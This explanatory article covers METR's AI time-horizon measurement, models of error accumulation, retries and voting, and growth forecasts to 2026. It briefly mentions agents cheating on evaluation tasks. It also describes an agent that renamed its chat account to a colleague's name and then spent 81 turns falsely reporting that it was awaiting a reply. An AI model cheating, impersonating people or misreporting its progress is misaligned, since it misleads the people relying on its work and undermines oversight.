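METR first tries each new model on a small development set of tasks that do not count towards the result. It uses these tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. If METR did this on the test tasks, the scaffold might suit those tasks and little else. Most models in the 2025 paper used the same basic scaffold, which let them run Python and shell commands. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 used slightly different ones because they had trouble with tools. GPT-2's context window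 was too small for any of the scaffolds, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on every task except the short ones, reasoning that the much stronger GPT-3 had also scored zero on the longer tasks.

Each agent then attempts every task several times, because results vary between runs. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task, and METR's later description of the process gives six. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but an evaluation takes at least a week or two. Some runs stop partway and need restarting, and METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget. METR also checks for signs of cheating, using both software and staff, and several reviewers examine the suspicious runs before it finalizes the scores.

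The final step before the calculation is to convert every result into a pass or a fail. Some tasks have only those two outcomes. On HCAST tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is the target that people had to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. Kwa and colleagues also ran the calculation with the graded scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was nearly two hours, about twice as long as with passes and fails. They think this overstates what recent models can do, because averaging half marks on a task is easier than matching a person half the time.

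### From passes and fails to a horizon

METR now has a human time for each task and a success rate for each agent on it. It fits a curve to them with this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. METR estimates h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

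The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are (h/t)^β.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and an 80% horizon one fifth as long, 24 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so 5^β = 4 and β is about 0.86 (with natural logarithms). A 12-minute task is a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, which gives odds of 10^0.86, or about 7.3 to 1, and a predicted success rate of about 88%. An eight-hour task is four times as long as the 50% horizon, and its predicted success rate is about 23%. Each doubling of task length reduces the odds by about 45%, so predicted success declines gradually, with no sudden cutoff.

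This slope is typical of METR's early results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks using base-2 logarithms, which corresponds to about 0.87 in the formula above.

METR fits h and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, because an agent that can do one can often do the others. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that until March 2026 the calculation also mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

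### The link to exam statistics

The method is adapted from item response theory, a set of statistical techniques used mainly for exams. In its standard two-parameter form, the chance that someone answers a question correctly is σ(β(ability − difficulty)), where β measures how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. Examiners estimate ability and difficulty together from everyone's answers, rating a question as harder when able candidates get it wrong and a candidate as more able when they get hard questions right.

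METR sets each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time a human takes, so it estimates only the agent's ability, not the difficulty. Ability is then on the same scale as difficulty, so METR can convert it into hours and minutes. METR also uses one slope per agent instead of one per task, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate because there are many more tasks than agents.

Nguyen and Fithian see this outside scale as the central idea of the method. They compare it to the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading ability, and contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory but estimates difficulty from the models' results. That index can combine many benchmarks, but its scores are harder to interpret than a number of hours. An agent's horizon in METR's method also does not depend on how other agents did, whereas in ordinary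 item response theory, adding new candidates can change the estimated difficulty of the questions and therefore everyone else's score.

The time horizon depends on human time being a reasonable stand-in for difficulty. Kwa and colleagues report that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success on the original tasks. That is a strong relationship, but some tasks could still be much easier or harder for agents than their length suggests.

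### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter, and why there is no 99% figure

In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. GPT-5 fits this pattern, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's March 2026 analysis put its 50% horizon at just under 12 hours, and the results imply an 80% horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. Someone who relied on the 50% figure but needed Opus 4.6 to succeed four times in five would therefore greatly overestimate the length of task it can handle.

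The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so they aren't separate measurements. As METR points out, an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the curve flattens to fit the new successes.

The formula gives a horizon of h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β) for any success rate p. For the example agent with the two-hour horizon, the 99% horizon would be about 35 seconds. But METR has very few tasks of that length, because 35 seconds falls in the gap between SWAA and HCAST, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

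A 99% horizon would also be very sensitive to small errors. In the same example, lowering the required reliability from 99% to 98% more than doubles the horizon, to about 79 seconds. Lowering it from 50% to 49% lengthens the horizon only from 120 minutes to about 126.

METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. METR estimates it would need around 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, since a narrower selection might omit the kind of task an agent fails in real use. Faulty scoring would also have to be limited to far fewer than 1% of the tasks. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80%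 horizons, which have grown at similar rates, but it has not measured this directly.

### Uncertainty about one model and about the trend

METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon with a bootstrap, a method that resamples the existing data as a stand-in for collecting new data. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and refits the curve to get a new horizon estimate. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting estimates.

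The intervals are wide. At the end of 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. For earlier models, the interval typically extended about a factor of two in each direction. The intervals mainly reflect which tasks happened to be in the collection, and they leave out any error in the human times.

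Much of this error is common to all the models. Two tasks that each take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for agents, and a task that is unexpectedly hard for one agent tends to be hard for others. If METR happens to have chosen tasks that are easy for agents, it will overestimate every agent's horizon. Suppose it measures one model at 10 minutes and a model released a year later at 40 minutes, and both figures are twice what they should be. The true horizons are 5 and 20 minutes, but the second is still four times the first, so the estimated growth rate is correct.

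This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single point on it. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates and found a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that various changes in how human times were handled moved the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

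The slope also matters more for forecasts. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes and horizons double every 218 days, so they reach a working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be delayed by about 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by about 4.8 years.

But an error cancels out only if it affects all the models equally. If METR's human times for long tasks are too high, they raise the time horizons of the strongest models most, because only those models complete many of the long tasks. The trend then looks steeper than it is. METR has few human times for its longest tasks, so this is hard to rule out.

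### The January 2026 revision

By late 2025 the best models could do most of the original tasks, and few were hard enough to show the limits of their abilities. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, describes a larger collection of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It also changed the wording, the human completion time or both for another 53. Most of the removed or changed tasks were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. According to METR's later analysis, the new collection consists of 157 HCAST tasks, 66 SWAA tasks and five from RE-Bench.

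The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for the strongest models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

However, most of the human times for these long tasks are estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks, one fewer than in the original collection, and used estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian find that 29% of all 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR compared estimates with measured times where it had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily take two hours or 32.

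METR remeasured 14 models with the new collection of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The new figures mostly lie within the old intervals, but the differences show how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. METR had also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models on the new tasks in both systems and found almost the same horizons, which suggests that the new tasks caused most of the change.

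Even the larger collection has no task longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

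## How errors build up, and what retries recover

METR's curve shows how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The simplest explanation is that longer tasks contain more steps that can go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to about 90%.

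In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps it takes for the success rate on a task to fall to 50%. The answer is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the success rate per step. This gives 69 steps for an agent with p = 99% and 693 for one with p = 99.9%. The second agent can handle tasks ten times as long, although the two would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore warn that short tests can make progress look slow while the length of task that models can complete is still growing exponentially.

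This arithmetic assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that steps fail independently, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents violate all three assumptions to some degree.

### A half-life for agents

Real tasks do not divide neatly into equal steps. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counts minutes of human working time instead. The model supposes that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in the next minute, however far it has got. Success then declines in the same way as a radioactive substance decays:

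p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time people take to do the task, and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot produce two days' work simply by doing it twice. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

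Ord judged in 2025 that the half-life model fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon should always be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, which would be 44 minutes for GPT-5 and nearly four hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's fitted curves, their 80% horizons are 25 minutes and about 1 hour 10 minutes, so success drops to 80% on shorter tasks than a constant risk of failure would imply.

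Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one number, k, to the half-life model:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for people. For most of the best models, k was between 0.6 and 0.9, and for people it was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower risk of failure overall, but k showed no clear trend as models improved.

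In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and abandoned the constant rate. Ord was persuaded because k was below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The data do not clearly favour the Weibull curve over METR's logistic one, however. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven models, with a slight advantage to the logistic curve in a combined analysis. This is how the three curves compare for the example agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes, using k = 0.6, which Ord gives as the typical value for AI agents:

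| | Half-life | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on a 12-minute task | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| Chance of success on an 8-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 80% horizon | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 104 seconds | 6 seconds | 35 seconds |

The Weibull and logistic curves nearly agree about the eight-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about six. The gap is wider in the curves fitted to METR's data, where Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is one twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as a more plausible description of how things fail, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high reliability would take more than 10,000 easy tasks, but METR has only 228 tasks of all lengths.

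The uncertainty matters for anyone who needs reliable agents. If the shape of the curve stays the same as horizons grow, the example agent's 99% horizon would have to double about six times to reach two hours under the half-life model, eight times under the logistic curve and ten times under the Weibull.

Even the better curves are approximations. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data, rather than assumed, how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An increase in an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. METR also notes that its results are becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as agents master more of its tasks.

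### Why the risk seems to fall

One possible explanation for a falling risk per minute is that an agent that has got through the early part of a task has probably understood it, and may be able to recover from later mistakes. Hamilton leans towards this explanation, and suggests that people have a lower k because they are better at correcting errors.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard ones and eight hours on the easy ones. It completes 6% of the hard two-hour tasks and 84% of the easy ones, an average of 45%. At eight hours, it completes almost none of the hard tasks and half of the easy ones, an average of 25%. If every task had the same constant risk of failure per minute, a 45% success rate at two hours would imply about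 4% at eight hours. The risk therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each kind of task.

These explanations are hard to separate using METR's data. Both the curves and the values of k come from whether agents passed or failed different tasks, and nothing measures when in a run an agent went wrong. As Hamilton acknowledges, longer tasks also tend to be more difficult, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to tell apart.

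The comparison with people has a similar problem. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If the risk of failure were constant for each hour of work, they would have succeeded on less than 1% of the 12-hour tasks. This could mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes. It could also be because the curve combines people of different ability, and the stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

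### Mistakes that agents repair and mistakes that spread

There is more direct evidence in the records of what agents do after something goes wrong. Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released about a year later, and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
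| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

GPT-4 often repeated actions that had already failed, whereas o1 usually adapted. Giving up early accounted for a larger share of o1's failures, but o1 failed on harder tasks, so this does not show that it was more inclined to give up. The samples are small, but the fall in repeated failed actions from 12 to 2 is large, and Kwa and colleagues count the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons time horizons have grown.

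Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in the first group tested, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. If it had been 99% accurate at every turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

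Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models stayed close to perfect, but the smaller ones did somewhat worse than at the start, apparently because of the length of the conversation. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning": a language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and after many mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation.

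Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the context helped other models, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs. Telling models to recheck their previous answers gave mixed results because the checks used up the context window and contained errors of their own.

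Reasoning also lengthened the chain of additions that a model could carry out in one go. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could do in one go while still being right at least 80% of the time. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, which would mean about one error per 10,000 additions if its errors were independent. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers from a list is far simpler than most work, so the results are weak evidence of how long current agents can work on a real project without going wrong. They show that errors need not build up at a fixed rate, and that training can change how a model responds to its own mistakes.

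In longer agent runs, the original mistake can stay hidden for some time. In the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after another two thirds of the run. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error.

Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run was already lost by then and needed someone to notice the wrong message, so those turns were not 81 further chances to fail.

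### What another attempt adds

If an agent fails a task, the simplest remedy is to let it start again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a checker recognises every correct result and rejects every wrong one. All k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1−p)^k

An agent that succeeds half the time would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and a 97% chance in five. An agent that succeeds one time in ten would need 22 attempts to have a 90% chance.

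Both the perfect checker and the independent attempts are strong assumptions. A proof checker such as Lean comes close to the first, but software tests and human reviewers sometimes accept bad work. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something. In each attempt, the chance of an accepted correct result is p, and the chance of an accepted wrong result is (1−p)f. The final result is therefore correct with probability:

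p / (p + (1−p)f)

If a checker accepts every correct result and one wrong result in ten, the share of accepted results that are correct depends on how often the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time produces 50 correct results and 50 wrong ones in 100 attempts. The checker accepts all 50 correct results and 5 of the wrong ones, so 91% of the accepted results are correct. If the agent succeeds only one time in ten, the checker accepts 10 correct results and 9 wrong ones, so only 53% are correct. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will eventually accept something, but they don't change these percentages.

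If this checker also rejected half of the correct results, the figures would fall to 83% and 36%. If it never accepted a wrong result, rejecting correct ones would only increase the number of attempts needed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in practice. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which of those really worked. Weaker models had a larger share of accepted programs that were wrong. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried. Most of the effect came from problems whose standard tests were poor.

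Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts to allow when a wrong program does harm. Even if attempts were free, the best limit was often below ten attempts. The agent solves the easy problems within a few attempts, and on the hard problems that remain, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. When a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good, it was sometimes best not to use a weak model at all. In the example with 10 correct and 9 wrong results, the retry loop would be harmful overall if each wrong result did twice as much harm as a correct one did good.

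### Why the same tasks keep failing

Retries also help less than the first formula predicts because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, its overall success rate is about 50%.

Retries can help only with the third of tasks that had mixed results. Even with a perfect checker, a second attempt would raise the overall success rate from 50% to about 58%, and a third to about 63%. No number of attempts would raise it above about 67%. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, the rate would reach 75% after two attempts and 88% after three. This division of tasks supports the idea that the apparent fall in risk comes partly from mixing easy and hard tasks.

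The limit is not absolute, because METR typically runs each task only about six times. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all six 74% of the time, but it would almost certainly solve the task within a few hundred attempts. Changing the model, the tools or the instructions could also let an agent sometimes succeed at a task it had always failed.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an agent based on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempted each of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite up to 250 times. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. The best agent at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. If every task had the same chance of being solved, the formula would give 58% for five attempts and practically 100% for 250.

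The 56% counts a task as solved if any attempt passed the tests that SWE-bench uses for scoring. Someone fixing a new bug does not have a ready-made set of tests for the right answer. Brown and colleagues studied retries without such a check on a set of maths problems. When they increased the number of attempts by a small Llama model from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried selecting one answer to submit, either by taking the most common answer or by having another model score the answers. With these methods, the share of problems answered correctly rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

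Starting again is also harder outside a test environment. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also note that some systems for restoring agents can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Retries therefore work best when the agent can start from a clean copy and a program can check the result, as with a mathematical proof or well-tested software.

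### Voting on a million small steps

Another approach is to catch errors at each step, before they can affect the next one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that the reasoning models of the time usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

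Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning. Each prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The software sampled answers until one had appeared three more times than any other, then passed the position in that answer to the next call. The system completed every move without an error.

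If the model gets a step right with probability p and its only alternative is one particular wrong answer, the chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is:

1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k)

The model's error rate per step was on the order of one in 1,000. Without voting, its chance of getting a million steps right would be practically zero. At exactly one error in 1,000, requiring a two-vote lead would raise the chance to about 35%, and a three-vote lead to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

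The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format. Long answers were a sign of confusion and were wrong around 10% of the time. Discarding them made the first two votes on a step less likely to both be wrong.

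Sinha and colleagues also tried voting on their running totals, with a different small model, but found only a marginal gain. This may be partly because they gave the model the whole conversation, including its earlier errors, which made the votes more likely to share a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues gave their model only the current position in each call.

An ordinary computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi far more cheaply. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to study execution, and they supplied the strategy. Their method requires steps small enough that the right answer is likely, and at least as likely as any wrong one, and answers that software can compare. Assigning several steps to each call quickly becomes impractical, because long answers rarely match exactly and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call.

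In a preliminary extension, agents also proposed ways to break up the problem and voted on them, with promising results for multiplying large numbers. This approach might suit procedures with fixed rules and one right answer at each step. Debugging a complicated system this way would be much harder because nobody can lay out the steps in advance.

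## How the time horizon has grown, 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a 50% time horizon of about two seconds. By November 2026 the best models had reached about a working week. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is 72,000 times as long, or about 16 doublings in seven and a half years. The pace of doubling varied, and forecasts differ widely depending on how people interpret the changes in pace.

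These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models:

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
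| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | about a working week | |

The estimates for GPT-2 and o1 come from the original 170 tasks, and the one for GPT-6 Astra comes from METR's November 2026 update. The rest come from the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 revision. Older articles often give different figures for the same models. For example, tdo's post gives 1 hour 32 minutes for o3.

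METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered this to about 12 when it corrected its calculation in March 2026. The interval is still very wide because too few tasks were beyond the model for METR to say with much confidence how high its horizon might be, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks in its collection estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

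The early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers these tasks unreliable. In September 2026, METR's page still had no figures for the later models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no usable figure. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Tasks that take people weeks

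The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in the update of November 20, 2026, are known as TH2. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. (The update also includes tests of judgement, on which the models did much worse.)

According to Faisal, most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Timing people on tasks this long is very expensive. The 2,529 hours of human attempts in METR's original study would cover only about 63 attempts at a 40-hour task, or 15 at a task that takes a working month.

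If the estimated times were twice the true times, the best horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40, a difference of less than four months' growth at the recent pace.

Agents have also completed some much longer projects outside METR's tests. In March 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra cited projects in which agents had written a web browser, written a C compiler, and moved a large game to a new platform. Cotra judged that each would take a person weeks or months, and that the results, though imperfect, were better than most people had expected. The projects had unusually precise specifications, and Cotra thought agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than 100 hours on such work. But these are selected successes, and nobody can calculate a horizon from them without a count of the failures.

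### How long a doubling takes

METR and others have published several doubling times, which cover different periods and use different tasks. The table converts each into the factor by which horizons would grow in a year:

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original paper | 207 days | 166 to 240 days | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to 2025, January 2026 recalculation | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6 times |
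| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | | 10 times |

METR's estimate of the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days after the January 2026 revision, but METR had not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the revised tasks and reused their old estimates. The revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, because it lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which slightly changes the trend.

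The choice of starting date matters even more. GPT-4o's horizon in May 2024 was barely longer than GPT-4's had been 14 months earlier. A trend that starts in 2024 therefore begins at the end of a slow period, which helps explain the short doubling time of 89 days. Estimates for single years also vary. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

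Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for November 2026. That is shorter than the doubling time since 2023 but longer than the one since 2024, so it does not show that growth sped up again during 2026. The models in the first table give a similar pace. Going from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, and the two models came out at most nine and a half months apart, which gives 3.3 months per doubling or less. However, the two estimates are based on different tasks.

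The time horizon must double 2.06 times to grow from a 40-hour working week to a 167-hour working month. That would take about 14 months if it doubles every 207 days, nine months if it doubles every 131 days, and just over seven months if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the best horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach a working month between April and November 2027.

### Whether growth is still speeding up

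METR fits an exponential trend, which has a constant doubling time, because it described the results from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did. In a hyperbolic trend, growth keeps speeding up until the horizon becomes infinite at a particular date. METR has also considered an S-shaped trend, which eventually levels off. But horizon growth has shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

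METR made this comparison before most of the fast growth. On the revised tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days) lies just below the interval for the whole period from 2019 (162 to 223 days), which suggests that growth sped up. On the original tasks, the two intervals overlap a good deal, so the evidence for a change depends partly on the revision.

Growth may have changed pace once, around 2024, and then settled at a new constant rate, or it may be speeding up continuously. These two patterns are hard to distinguish. If one doubling took 131 days and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the first four would take 451 days, compared with 524 at a constant rate. The 73-day gap is only a little more than half a doubling, and the uncertainty interval for a single model's time horizon often extends a full doubling in each direction.

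After that, the two trends separate quickly. The ever-shorter doublings add up to 1,310 days, at which point the horizon would be infinite. At a constant rate, it would by then have grown about a thousandfold. Researchers have found that a steady exponential, a faster-than-exponential curve and even a curve that levels off fit the results from 2023 to the end of 2025 about equally well.

An agent would have an infinite time horizon if its chance of success stayed at or above 50% however long the task was. Cotra suggests that something like this could happen because longer projects are easier to divide. A one-hour task, such as debugging one failing test, is almost impossible to split up, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and people nearly always divide projects that take years. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter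 ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces.

Cotra doubts that this would work completely. Projects benefit when everyone involved understands the whole, and dividing a six-month project into parts that people could do without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and can keep doing tedious work, so they could write far more documentation than human teams do. If Cotra is right, the horizon could start to grow much faster once it passes a few weeks. The results so far would show little sign of this, because nearly all of them come from shorter tasks.

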